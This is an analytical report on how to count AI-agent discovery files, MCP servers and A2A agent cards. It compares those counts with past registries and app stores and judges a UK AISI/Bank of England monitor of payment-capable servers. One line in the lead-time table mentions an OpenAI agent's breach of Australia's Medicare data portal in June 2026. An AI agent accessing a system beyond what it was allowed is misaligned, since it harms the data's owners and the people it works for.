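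Many sites respond to a request for a missing page with their home page or an error message and the code 200, which means success. A scan that relies on the code alone would count these replies as files. In a crawl of 28 large companies' domains, veda.ng checked the content of every reply with code 200. Skipping this check in a large crawl for a rare format would badly inflate the count. If one in a thousand of the 36.1 million domains sent a false success, the crawl would record about 36,000 agent cards that don't exist, more than a hundred for every real one.

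Next, the program validates the content. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues discarded any reply that was not valid JSON with all eight required fields. An `llms.txt` file is harder to validate because it is ordinary text.

A more thorough scan also contacts the advertised address. Lumar's scanner opens an MCP connection to the endpoint on a server card and reports a fault if it gets an ordinary web page back or if every advertised address returns "not found". It doesn't treat a refusal for lack of authorisation as a fault, since a working server may require a login.

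A scan of websites can report almost no server cards even if many servers have them, because the cards may not be at the addresses it checks. Cloudflare's *Implement MCP Server Card* tells site owners to put the card at `/.well-known/mcp/server-card.json`. MCP Playground Online (2026) described a proposal in September to name the file `server-cards.json`, and Serra (2026), in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, proposed `/.well-known/mcp-server`. The format that the MCP project accepted on 6 October 2026 instead reserves an address under the server's own address, so a program has to know where the server is before it can request the card. Owners may still use a well-known address, but the accepted format doesn't recommend one.

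The content of a server card has changed too. Jesus and Morrison's example, from an early draft, lists the server's tools with their inputs. Lumar's example, in the accepted format, has only a name, a description, a version and an address, so anyone who wants to count the tools still has to connect to the server.

### Measured adoption

| Format | Sample | Date | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| `llms.txt` | Top 10,000 sites | May 2026 | About 4.7% |
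| API catalogues and MCP server cards combined | Up to 200,000 most visited domains | April 2026 | Fewer than 15 sites |
| A2A agent cards | 36.1 million registered domains | Domain list from March 2026 | 310 |
| A2A agent cards | 22,341 hosts of API companies | July 2026 | 65 |

The `llms.txt` figure comes from Aglarond (2026), which estimates that about 0.9 per cent of leading sites had a valid file in July 2025. These figures are provisional because Aglarond published them as a sample from an unfinished report. If they are right, adoption grew fivefold in ten months, but an agent would still find no valid file on 95 of every 100 leading sites.

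The second row comes from a Cloudflare scan, which webhosting.today (2026) dates to April. The scan also found `robots.txt`, the long-established file of rules for web crawlers, on 78 per cent of sites. Only 4 per cent had used it to state their preferences about AI use, and 3.9 per cent could send agents a plain-text version of a page. The server-card result is out of date because the scan came before the MCP project settled the format. Lumar describes adoption as "early pilots" and knows of no later measurement.

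The results are similar in a small sample of large companies. Hard2bit (2026), a security company, checked 59 domains of big EU enterprises for 12 signs of readiness for agents and found that 11 of the signs appeared on none of the domains. Even in a random sample of 59, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

These figures depend most on which domains were checked. Agent cards turned up on about one in 116,000 registered domains but about one in 344 of the API companies' hosts, a rate some 340 times higher. Companies that sell APIs have more reason to publish a card than a restaurant or a school does. The API list also included hosts such as documentation sites, while a company's registered domain is usually just its main address.

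### Public A2A endpoints

An A2A endpoint needs separate treatment because another agent answers the request. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the calling agent starts with one or more addresses, which may come from a registry or its own configuration. It fetches the cards, and its model reads them and chooses an agent, which carries out the task and returns the result. The second agent uses its own tools and credentials, and the card doesn't show how many systems that agent can reach.

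Lane's count of public cards that fully follow the A2A standard rose 93-fold in under four months. In July 2026, 65 providers had a card, and Lane judged that 10 of them followed the standard fully. A later, undated version of the catalogue's page, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, shows 421 providers, 258 of them conformant, with 2,667 skills. By mid-November, the number of conformant cards had reached 934 (Lane, 2026, *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*).

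Part of this rise may come from the conformance test. In July, Lane counted `supportedInterfaces` as a mistake for `additionalInterfaces`, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list it as a required field in version 1.0. Lane also marked cards down for lacking a `url` or a `protocolVersion`, neither of which is among the 14 fields they list. The July test appears to have used an older version of the format, and a card written correctly for version 1.0 would have failed it. The low figure of 10 is therefore weak evidence that companies were publishing broken cards.

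Small rules can change the total in other ways. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) reports that APIs.io excluded 53 cards in September because they lacked the same field. *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) reports that the A2A command-line tool rejected APIs.io's own card a month later.

Companies that host documentation account for more of the growth. *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) reports that most of the companies in Lane's November series had a card that came from their documentation host and listed one generic skill. If a hosting service starts generating cards for all its customers, hundreds can appear at once without any customer having built an agent. These cards may also explain why Lane found three times as many as the scan of 36.1 million domains, since a scan that requests only the main domain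 misses cards on a documentation host.

Some agent cards give the address of an MCP server instead of an A2A endpoint. Pydantic, a software company, publishes one, and so does Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings whose card lists 16 skills. Lane suggests that companies use the agent card because it is the only widely known format for describing what agents can do on a site. Adding the number of agent cards to the number of MCP servers would count these endpoints twice.

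No figure exists for how many public A2A agents work. Lane's scan fetched cards, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judged only what the cards contained, so neither shows that an agent would complete a task. Lists of organisations that support A2A don't provide the figure either, because a company can contribute code to the protocol, or use it between its own agents behind a firewall, without publishing a card. A company with no interest in A2A can also appear among the 934 because of its documentation host.

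### Files without abilities and abilities without files

An `llms.txt` file saves an agent time but usually adds nothing to what the agent can do, because any agent that can fetch the file can also fetch the pages it links to. A generic card on a documentation site adds little more.

Scores that combine several files have the same weakness. Search Engine Journal describes a site that scored 25 out of 100 on Cloudflare's readiness test and 33 after its owner added AI preferences to `robots.txt`. The site still failed all six checks for APIs, logins, MCP and skills, so agents could do no more there than before.

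A few discovery files do lead to something an agent can use. Lane singles out the card of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, as one that points to real work. Neon's plain-text page for agents gives the command for creating a database without an account, so an agent with a shell could have a working database moments after reading it. This is possible only because the agent already has a shell and Neon accepts anonymous projects.

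The opposite error, missing a site that agents can use because it has no file, is probably far more common. A bank may publish none of these files, yet an agent with a customer's signed-in browser can make a payment on its website. Companies also choose between formats. *Splunk Put An A2A Card On Its Agent Observability Docs* (Lane, 2026) compares three software-monitoring companies. Splunk had an agent card on its documentation, while Datadog and New Relic had skipped the card and used MCP. A count of agent cards would include Splunk and miss both competitors.

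APIs.io's catalogue missed Neon's MCP server, which is partly why it rated the company 24.7 for agent readiness. In October 2026, 28 per cent of all deployments of Neon's functions (small programs that run on its machines) came through that server, according to *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI*. A monitor using the catalogue would have classed Neon as barely prepared for agents, even though it is one of the better-documented cases of agents changing an outside system.

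The server's address may explain the miss. The server runs at `mcp.neon.tech`, while the company's website is `neon.com`, so a program that checked only the website's fixed addresses could easily overlook it. *Kong gives every Dev Portal an MCP server* (2026) reports that the same catalogue lost track of an MCP server from Kong, an API management company. *Vespa built a public MCP server* (2026) reports that the catalogue also had no record of a public server from the search company Vespa. APIs.io deserves credit for publishing its own omissions, and other catalogues probably have similar ones.

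Scanning for the servers themselves is slower but doesn't rely on cards. MCP servers have no predictable port or DNS entry that identifies them, so *Exposed by Design* had to combine eleven kinds of source, including package registries and security certificate records, to confirm its 640 servers.

### Willingness, permission and access

Discovery files are best read as evidence that site owners are willing to receive agents. A file isn't evidence of this if a documentation host generated it and the owner never noticed. An agent card that lists specific skills is better evidence, because somebody had to write them.

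The boat-tour company's agent card shows that it would like agents to make bookings, but the card does not by itself give an agent permission or access. The company can still turn away a particular agent or require a customer's approval for each payment. An agent that has read the card also needs a way to send A2A messages, and perhaps a login and a customer's payment card details. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* similarly separates finding an agent's address, learning what it does, and establishing trust and authorisation. An agent card mainly helps with the second of these.

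Agents can still reach only what a developer has connected by hand, according to API Evangelist, Lane's site, which also notes that MCP and A2A both launched without a way for a client to learn where to look. A newer file, `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`, is meant to provide one. Until agents routinely use such files, a company could publish a perfect card and receive no tasks, while its customers' agents kept using its website through a browser.

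## Earlier counts of APIs, apps and assistant add-ons

Companies were publishing machine-readable lists of services long before MCP. The oldest have closed, so their totals can be compared with what people went on to use. The closest precedents are the public web-service registries of the early 2000s and ProgrammableWeb, a directory of APIs. Mobile app stores and the add-ons for Alexa and ChatGPT resemble MCP less but reached much larger totals.

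### Web-service registries

In the early 2000s a "web service" was a program that other programs could call over the internet in a standard message format. Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI) was a standard for registries of these services. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran the main public registry, the UDDI Business Registry, on servers that copied each other's entries. A publisher wrote a file describing a service's operations and address, then registered the file's location. A client program could search the registry, fetch the file and call the service. The official MCP registry has much the same design.

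In a December 2005 notice, the three companies said the registry held "over 50,000 replicated entries". OASIS, the standards body that took over UDDI, has preserved the notice as *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*. Most of the entries were probably not services, because the registry also held records of businesses and technical specifications. *A Survey of Public Web Services* (Kim and Rosu, 2003) found more than 5,000 technical entries, of which only about 1,000 referred to a web service.

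They then checked whether the services worked, repeating the test every week from August 2003 to January 2004. Their program first tried to download each description file. If it succeeded, it sent the service a harmless message that didn't fit the required format, and counted the service as alive if it replied with a proper error. By the end, the registry had about 1,200 services, according to the Kim and Rosu paper of 2004. About 67 per cent had no retrievable file, and about 16 per cent of the rest were down. That leaves roughly

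1,200 × 0.33 × 0.84 ≈ 330 working services

or 28 per cent of those registered. Over the six months the number of registered services rose slightly while the number with a retrievable file fell slightly.

Many of the working services were of little use to anyone. In October 2003, 54 services disappeared when a server for a Microsoft programming contest went offline. The largest host was a site of programming examples. A March 2004 post on an OASIS mailing list, *Production UDDI?*, warned that the registry's data "cannot be trusted" because many people published test entries while learning. Fake listings had also been a problem in the registry's early years, according to Search Engine Watch's *UDDI Business Registry Closing* (2005).

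Kim and Rosu also examined Amazon's service, which people did use. Its 20 operations let a program search the shop and fill a shopping cart, but it would add only one to a count of services, as a contest entry would. Across all the services they studied, more than 46 per cent of operations had names beginning with "get", which suggests that about half only read data. The proportion is similar for MCP tools. An analysis by the company Bloomberry, cited by Nordic APIs, classed 52 per cent of 4,126 tools as read operations and 25 per cent as write operations.

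The public UDDI registry closed on 12 January 2006. Its operators said that it had been meant mainly to prove that the standard worked, and that it had far exceeded this goal. Tilkov (2005), in *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued*, called this "pure revisionist history". A Microsoft employee's blog post, *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (Microsoft, 2005), explained the closure more convincingly. It said that anyone could publish, but nobody paid for upkeep, checked quality or removed old entries. A few months earlier, Tonkin (2005), in *UDDI and IESR*, had judged the idea of a public "Yellow Pages" for web services essentially dead, mainly because businesses preferred to control their own registries. A Gartner research note of February 2005, quoted in Cover Pages' *Universal Description, Discovery, and Integration (UDDI)*, reported that fewer than 10 per cent of businesses used UDDI even for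 their internal registries.

Web services outlasted the registry. Al-Masri and Mahmoud's *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* compared the services listed in the remaining UDDI registries with those found through search engines.

| | UDDI registries | Search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Services found, October 2006 | 1,248 | 951 |
| Services found, October 2007 | 1,405 | 3,672 |
| Of the 2007 services: link worked | 661 | 3,372 |
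| Of the 2007 services: valid description | 242 | 2,942 |

Of the registered services, 17 per cent had a valid description, compared with 80 per cent of those from search engines. Search engines revisit pages and drop dead links, which partly explains the gap. The 17 per cent figure may also be a little low, because the validity check removed duplicates as well as broken files.

The growth rates differ even more. In one year the registries grew by 13 per cent, while the number of services found through search engines nearly quadrupled. Some of that rise may have come from search engines indexing more of the web, but anyone who followed only the registries would have concluded that web services had stalled. The registries' total therefore overstated how many of their own services worked, yet was still lower than the number of services that existed.

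### ProgrammableWeb

John Musser launched ProgrammableWeb in 2005 as a directory of APIs and mashups. A mashup is an application that combines services from several sources, for example by showing photos on a map. The directory is unusually informative because each mashup is public evidence that somebody used the APIs it combines.

In its first years the directory tracked real activity. Musser (2008), in *Open APIs*, reported that it listed more than 1,000 APIs and 3,400 mashups, and that 60 per cent of all eBay listings came through eBay's API. *Innovation in the Programmable Web* (2009), which analysed data from December 2005 to 2007, found that mashups followed a power law, with a few APIs appearing in a great many mashups and most appearing in few. It also found a shorter tail than in sales of books and films, so obscure APIs contributed less to the total than obscure books do.

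*Data Correction and Evolution Analysis of the ProgrammableWeb Service Ecosystem* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the directory had 23,881 APIs and 7,973 mashups by January 2021. Since 2008, the number of APIs had grown about 24-fold and the number of mashups little more than twofold, so the ratio had gone from more than three mashups per API to about three APIs per mashup. This change overstates the fall in API use, because developers had moved from mashups to mobile apps, which call APIs without appearing in the directory. Still, the number of APIs in the directory was no longer closely related to the use it recorded.

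In 2020 the researchers also tested whether the APIs still existed. They counted an API as dead if its description said so, or if its address was unreachable or returned "not found".

| | Listed as available | Listed as dead |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 10,534 | – |
| Failed the test | 11,111 | 1,934 |

Of the 21,645 APIs listed as available, 48.7 per cent passed. By coincidence, almost exactly the same share of local MCP servers started in Afsar's sample. ProgrammableWeb's entries were up to 15 years old and only had to respond at an address, while the MCP servers came from a registry less than a year old and had to start from a fresh installation. Mashups fared worse than APIs, with 80.4 per cent listed as available but only 32.0 per cent actually available.

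Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of working APIs began to fall after 2014, while the directory's total kept rising. Developers added new APIs at a steady rate, but old ones stopped working increasingly quickly, especially after 2018.

The year of the peak is uncertain, however. ProgrammableWeb's own dates were useless for most dead APIs, since many were listed as April 2014, including one submitted in January 2020. The researchers instead drew lifespans for most dead APIs from a normal distribution fitted to the more reliable deaths of 2018 to 2020. If APIs in earlier years had longer or shorter lifespans, the peak would move. The test results for 2020 don't depend on this assumption.

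Some of the directory's growth came from providers splitting existing APIs. Facebook, for example, split its single API into separate ones for advertising, marketing and other purposes, so one entry became four. Only seven of the unavailable APIs had been split this way, but they included Google Maps, Facebook and Twitter, which were among the most used. Of the working mashups that relied on an unavailable API, more than half relied only on APIs that had been split.

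Use also stayed concentrated. The most common pair, Twitter and Google Maps, appeared in 185 mashups, and most mashups used fewer than three APIs. The researchers linked two APIs if a working mashup used both. The largest connected group shrank from 2013 onwards and had fewer than 200 APIs by 2020, under 2 per cent of those that still worked. APIs that developers used alone or in private software would not appear in this group, so the 2 per cent figure does not measure the share of APIs in use.

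The directory was better at showing which kinds of service mattered than how many there were. Mapping was central throughout, and e-commerce grew from a small category into one of the largest. But the directory missed the growth in AI services, an important new category. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Baidu had spent years promoting APIs for speech recognition, language processing and image recognition, and Liu and colleagues found that ProgrammableWeb had not included these APIs among its more than 23,000 entries.

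ProgrammableWeb closed in October 2022, after passing from Alcatel-Lucent to MuleSoft and then to Salesforce. *ProgrammableWeb is Shutting Down* (Lane, 2022) describes it as ending up a static directory attached to a "pay for play blog". *7 MCP Registries Worth Checking Out* (Simpson, 2025) reports that it listed more than 25,000 APIs at the end. The closure removed all of them from the count without affecting whether they worked. Other directories together had hundreds of thousands of entries by 2025.

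### App stores

App stores have far more users than either registry, but their app totals are just as loosely related to use. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that in the third quarter of 2019 the top 1 per cent of publishers had about 80 per cent of all new downloads from Apple's and Google's stores. The remaining publishers, more than 780,000, averaged fewer than 8,000 downloads each. Many must have had almost none, since the more successful ones raise the average.

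App stores also contain many copies. In a 2014 study of more than a million apps on Google Play, Viennot, Garcia and Nieh found that roughly a quarter of the free ones duplicated others.

The number of apps on Google Play later fell by nearly half, from about 3.4 million at the start of 2024 to about 1.8 million in April 2025, according to the analytics company Appfigures. In between, Google had tightened its rules to bar apps that did very little, such as those that only displayed some text or a single wallpaper. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed over the same period. Most Android users probably didn't notice the drop, which suggests that the total was a poor measure of what people could do with their phones.

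### Alexa skills, ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs

Assistant add-ons resemble MCP servers more closely than APIs or apps do, because they too extend what a conversational program can do. Amazon announced in 2019 that its voice assistant, Alexa, had more than 100,000 "skills", its name for add-ons by outside developers. In early 2017, when there were about 7,000 skills, the analytics company VoiceLabs found that 69 per cent of them had at most one customer review. It also estimated that someone who tried a new voice app had a 3 per cent chance of still using it in the second week. Few users write reviews, so the 69 per cent figure is weak evidence of low use by itself, but the 3 per cent figure measures use directly.

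In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services. Developers had published about a thousand when OpenAI withdrew them in April 2024. OpenAI had already introduced a replacement, custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. In January 2024, it announced that users had created more than three million of them.

The two totals are useful to compare because they come from the same company, less than a year apart. A plugin needed a working API and a developer to describe it. Anyone with a paid account could make a custom GPT in a few minutes by describing it in a chat, and connecting it to an outside service was optional. The three million custom GPTs also included private ones that only their makers could open. The second total was about three thousand times the first, but much of the difference arose because custom GPTs were so easy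 to make, and most of them gave ChatGPT no access to any new system.

OpenAI started a third catalogue, of apps built on MCP, in October 2025. The travel company Expedia was among the first partners for both plugins and apps. A count of plugins would have shown ChatGPT's access to outside services falling to zero in April 2024, although the companies were still running the same services and were willing to reconnect them.

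### Publishing costs and later totals

The early totals were informative because publishing took work. A developer who spent days building a mapping service in 2006 presumably expected somebody to want it, so growth in the mapping category was a reasonable sign of demand. Once publishing took little work, developers could add entries with much less confidence that anyone would use them, and the totals increasingly reflected how easy it was to add one.

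MCP has moved through these stages much faster. ProgrammableWeb took more than 15 years to reach about 24,000 APIs, while the official MCP registry passed that number of servers within a year of opening. AI tools help write most new servers, and most publishers register only one, so MCP's totals probably already depend more on how easy it is to publish a server than on demand. The early data may still be more useful than the recent data for judging which kinds of system developers thought agents would need.

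The argument doesn't imply that agents will use MCP less. Use of web APIs and mobile apps kept growing while these counts stagnated, collapsed or ended. Each time, the total stopped being a reliable measure of the activity it was supposed to represent, and it could overstate or understate that activity.

These four cases are also a small, non-random sample. Researchers had more reason to test directories that looked neglected, and a registry that closed is more newsworthy than one that worked. The totals of some well-kept lists may have remained good indicators for decades. The search engines' results in 2007 suggest that such a list would need regular checks and the removal of anything that no longer works.

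Simpson argues that MCP registries can limit the sprawl that derailed API directories because they are more machine-readable by design. UDDI is strong evidence against this, since its designers built it for programs to search and it still filled up with test entries and dead links. Simpson also writes that the official MCP registry verifies every server by contacting it every five seconds. Such checks would improve on UDDI, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the registry holding only metadata, or with the results of Afsar's sample.

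### Agents don't browse a shop

The analogy is weakest in assuming that a person chooses the tool. Someone looking for an app sees the first few results and rarely scrolls further, and an Alexa user has to know that a skill exists and often what it is called. Both limits concentrate use on a few famous products. An agent can search thousands of tool descriptions for each task and pick one that nobody has used for months, now that designs like Cloudflare's have reduced the computation needed to read long tool lists. If agents come to choose tools this way, obscure MCP servers could get a much larger share of use than obscure apps did.

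UDDI's designers had also expected programs to find and call services without human help, but this didn't happen. One reason may be that client programs in 2003 could match keywords and data types but could not work out what a service was for. Al-Masri and Mahmoud found that most of the descriptions they collected had little or no documentation. A language model can often infer the purpose of a badly documented tool from its name and inputs, try it, and read the error message if the call fails. UDDI is therefore a poor guide to how well automatic selection will work now.

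But better selection would not remove every cause of concentration. Somebody usually still has to trust a server enough to connect it, and people trust well-known publishers more, as they do in app stores. MCP installs are already highly concentrated, but they mostly come from people and automated builds, so they don't show what agents would choose if they were free to connect to anything.

The analogy also fails because an agent can write a missing integration itself. ProgrammableWeb's users had to build a service or do without if they couldn't find a ready-made one, and a phone owner who can't find an app usually has to do without it. The catalogue was a fair guide to the most these users could do. An agent with a code interpreter, an API's documentation and a credential can connect to a system that no catalogue lists.

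Agents' better selection makes each published server more valuable, since an agent might find a use for it, but their ability to write integrations makes published servers less necessary. UDDI, app stores and Alexa can't show which effect will be larger, because their users had neither ability to the same degree. Logs of tool calls could show this if they recorded how often agents chose a server their user had never selected, and how often they wrote their own code for a service that already had a server.

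## What a count can warn a risk monitor about

Public authorities have made one documented attempt to monitor risk by counting MCP servers. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Bank of England began studying how AI agents could affect financial stability, according to the Bank's *The BoE’s approach to innovation in AI, DLT, quantum computing*. One result was a monitor that counts public MCP servers with payment tools. Stein developed it at AISI with help from Bank staff and describes it as part of a trial.

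Central banks have a particular reason to care about agents that can make payments. If many agents run on the same model and have tools for moving deposits, they could all withdraw money at once in response to the same rumour. Stein calls this an "agent bank run" and notes that such risks are still mostly theoretical.

### How the payments monitor works

The monitor starts with the 19,388 servers in Stein's census. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads each server's documentation, describes the system the server acts on, and notes which payment details its tools take as input, such as an amount and a recipient's address. It then scores the server from 0 to 4.

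| Score | What the server does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments | Desktop Commander, which controls a computer |
| 1 | Shows payment information | A server that reads bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Creates a payment request or link | A server that generates payment links |
| 3 | Pays through another company | A server that uses Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pays directly | A server that sends cryptocurrency from a wallet |

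The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's web summary gives 46 for January 2025 and over 1,200 for January 2026. Both pairs of figures work out to growth of about 31 per cent a month. Many of the servers handle cryptocurrency and can make direct transfers that may be irreversible.

It is less clear what the 1,578 servers can do. Stein writes that they can execute payments, which corresponds to scores of 3 and 4. But his chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools, which could include servers that only show a balance.

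Six people checked the model's scores and agreed with them 83 per cent of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most servers have nothing to do with payments. If the caption is right, about 92 per cent of servers score 0, so giving every server in a random sample a 0 would match the model more often than the six checkers did. A sample of 100, the size Stein used for his other checks of servers, would also contain only about eight payment servers. Scoring errors matter less for the trend than for the total, as long as the model makes them at a steady rate.

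Payment servers also grew no faster than public tools in general. Their number rose 34-fold, while the number of tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same months. At about nine tools per server, the 4,888 tools at the start would imply some 530 servers, of which the 47 payment servers were 9 per cent. At the end, payment servers were 8 per cent of all servers. The figures therefore don't show developers turning to payments in particular.

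### What a regulator could conclude

A regulator could reasonably conclude that developers were publishing many ways for agents to move money, and that cryptocurrency deserved attention first. It could then ask the companies behind the servers how people use them. Stein intends the monitor as an early scan to help authorities decide where to request interviews and usage data.

The regulator could not tell from the count how much money agents move, because the count doesn't show how many of the servers work, how many are connected to a funded account, or whether a person approves each payment. A server with a score of 4 may be connected to a wallet containing £5, while one with a score of 3 may be connected to a company's main account.

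The risk of an agent bank run also depends on the number of accounts, not servers. The count would rise by only one if a bank published a server and two million customers connected their agents to it, but by 500 if 500 developers each published a wallet server that nobody else used.

The count misses all payments made through general-purpose tools. Desktop Commander scores 0, although an agent that controls a computer can make a transfer on a bank's website. Servers with too little documentation to judge also score 0. AISI's dashboard of installs covers November 2024 to February 2026, so its newest data are now about ten months old, a serious drawback in a method meant to give early warning.

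The Bank has continued to work on agents since Stein's results, but no public statement appears to link that work to the number of payment servers. In April 2026 the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the collaboration with AISI was continuing (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The letter describes how the Bank monitors AI through a survey, roundtables with firms and meetings with market participants, but doesn't mention counts of tools.

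The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence of financial firms using advanced AI in ways that would threaten the whole system. The committee still expected the risks to grow and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. By July, staff were doing "deep dives" on both, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The committee also asked whether regulators have the indicators they need to monitor how AI systems behave collectively.

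A count of servers gives little information about agents' authority or behaviour, the subjects of two later developments. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, plans rules on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's committee examined in November what could happen if many agents respond to similar information.

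### Does a public server come first?

Stein argues that public servers give early warning because developers publish them before large companies offer the same function. His examples are the unofficial Google Calendar server and a wallet server for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The table adds three cases that he doesn't use to test lead time.

| System | First public MCP server | Event to predict | Lead time |
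|---|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar | December 2024 | Built into Claude, April 2025 | 4 months |
| Google Calendar | December 2024 | Built into ChatGPT, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Coinbase wallet | January 2025 | Official server, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Coinbase wallet | January 2025 | Agent wallet announced on a website, mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Everyday payments | By January 2025 | Agents routinely complete purchases | At least 17 months, if it happens |
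| Expedia | After MCP's release in November 2024 | ChatGPT plugin, 2023 | None, since the plugin came first |
| Australia's Medicare data portal | None known | Breach by an OpenAI agent, June 2026 | None |

The first four rows are encouraging, but they cover only two systems, and Stein chose both after he knew what had happened. Google Calendar is also an easy case, because it is a popular service with an existing API and it was easy to guess that chatbots would connect to it. In all four rows, the later event is a product's release or announcement, which may come long before many people use the product and even longer before it causes harm.

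For everyday payments, the count could be a false alarm or a warning that hasn't come true yet. In June 2026, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still carried out the transactions. By then, the first payment servers were at least 17 months old. A regulator who expected the payment count to give about four months' notice, as in the calendar example, would have been wrong about ordinary shoppers. Breeden's remark was about shopping, though, so developers who trade cryptocurrency may already let agents pay.

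The last two rows are misses of different kinds. Expedia's plugin predates MCP, so it isn't a fair test of the monitor, but it shows that agents may reach a system before it has a public server. No count of integrations would have included the Medicare portal.

A proper test would need to measure both false alarms and misses. To measure false alarms, researchers could draw 200 servers at random from those published in early 2025 and check how many of the systems behind them had a connector from a major AI vendor a year later. To measure misses, they could check how many of the 1,227 connectors in Claude's directory came after an unofficial public server for the same system. Suppose 90 per cent of the connectors did, but only 5 per cent of the sampled servers had been followed by a connector. The monitor would then miss one connector in ten, but it would raise 19 false alarms for every correct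 warning.

### Do the count and use grow together?

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools in Stein's data rose 36-fold, and monthly installs rose about 175-fold. The number of tools therefore doubled about every eleven weeks, and monthly installs about every seven and a half.

The two rose together, which is a minimum requirement for a useful indicator. But the market started from almost nothing, so nearly every measure would have risen steeply over those months, including page views and conference ticket sales. The install data also cover only a fifth of Stein's servers.

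In Stein's data, installs rose about 2.7-fold each time the number of tools doubled, but this relationship does not seem to have held afterwards. The official registry grew 22-fold between 30 April and 5 December 2026. If the same relationship had applied to its servers, installs would have risen more than 80-fold. They rose only about 1.5-fold, from the 67 million that PulseMCP estimated for April to the 99.1 million that AgentMarketIndex counted for the 30 days to 5 December.

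This comparison is rough, because the two install figures cover different servers and much of the registry's growth may have come from developers registering old servers late. Still, installs grew much faster than the count in the first period and apparently much more slowly in the second. A regulator who knew only that listings had doubled could not tell whether use had doubled too.

Comparing categories would be more informative, because it would show whether those with the fastest growth in servers also had the fastest growth in installs. General-purpose servers do not fit this pattern in Stein's data, since their share of installs rose while their share of published servers did not.

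### The correlation with exposure to AI

Cohere compared its tool data with a forecast of which jobs AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had rated whether a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time needed for each task in the O*NET database without lowering quality. These ratings give each occupation a theoretical exposure. Across 178 occupations, Cohere found a correlation of 0.54 between exposure and the coverage of tasks by public tools, so exposure accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in coverage (0.54 squared).

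The result suggests that developers tend to build tools where AI suits the work. In support of this, Cohere also found that in 65 occupations, experts' judgements of what AI could do predicted which tasks had tools, while workers' wishes about what to automate did not.

The correlation doesn't show that a tool count measures what agents can reach, because neither exposure nor coverage measures access. Cohere matched 143 tools to the work of clinical data managers, who look after the records of medical trials. That doesn't show whether any agent can open or change a particular hospital's trial records. Exposure would be the same whether every hospital had connected an agent or none had.

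The 178 occupations are also the ones with enough matched tools to analyse. Of the 923 occupations Cohere examined, 419 had no tools, so the correlation may not hold across the whole workforce. Because both measures rely on O*NET's task descriptions, a job that O*NET describes mainly in terms of software would probably score highly on both.

To validate a count, researchers would have to compare it with what agents can actually reach. They could visit a sample of companies and list every system on which an agent can complete an authorised operation. If agents could most often act on the kinds of system with the most public servers, the count would be a reasonable guide to their reach.

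### Five measures to replace the count

A risk monitor could replace the single count with a few measures. The effective number in the second row shows how concentrated use is, and the third row could use the weights for privilege and consequence described earlier.

| Measure | Who holds the data | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct live services: outside systems with at least one working public server | Anyone can collect them from code, documentation and connection tests | Hosted servers with private code may not reveal which services they use |
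| Effective number of integrations in use, based on tool calls | AI vendors, server operators and gateway companies | Different vendors' logs are hard to combine, and frequent calls may be trivial |
| Privileged integrations connected: accounts in which an agent can pay, delete or change permissions | The services that issue the credentials, and employers | A service may not be able to tell an agent from other software, and some connections are never used |
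| General-purpose share of tool calls | AI vendors and makers of coding agents | The tool's name doesn't show which system the agent reached |
| Private share of servers or calls | AI providers and gateway companies | Local servers and companies that run their own models are missing |

Suppose the number of payment servers doubles from 1,500 to 3,000 in a year. In one scenario, the new servers are copies that nobody uses, and agents can still pay from only 10,000 accounts. In another, the number of accounts agents can pay from rises to two million, and three payment services handle nearly all the calls. The count is the same in both scenarios, but the second is far more worrying for a central bank. The third measure would show the rise in connected accounts, and a low effective number would show that calls are concentrated in a few services.

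Outsiders can collect only the first of the five measures. An authority would need legal powers or voluntary cooperation to collect the others, and the data would probably arrive later than a public listing. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI roughly every two years, most recently for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). A survey like this could ask about privileged connections, but the field changes a lot in two years. It also covers regulated firms, so it could miss an agent that a bank's customer runs at home.

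Stein proposes other measures for finance, such as agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, and how closely their actions correlate. He also points out that authorities need risk models to decide what level of agent activity is dangerous. Without such models, a regulator can't tell how many payment servers should prompt action.

Payment systems could supply some of this evidence. In the Bank Underground blog post *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) argues that financial infrastructure could be a practical chokepoint for monitoring and controlling agents. A bank records a transfer whether the agent used an MCP server, a browser or its own code. But the bank also has to know that an agent made the transfer, which the FCA's planned rules on agent identity might help with. Cryptocurrency transfers between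 private wallets may not pass through a bank or card network.

### Payments and other narrow functions

Stein warns that his method "will cease to be useful" if agents build their own tools, and expects counts to reveal less about particular sectors as general-purpose tools spread.

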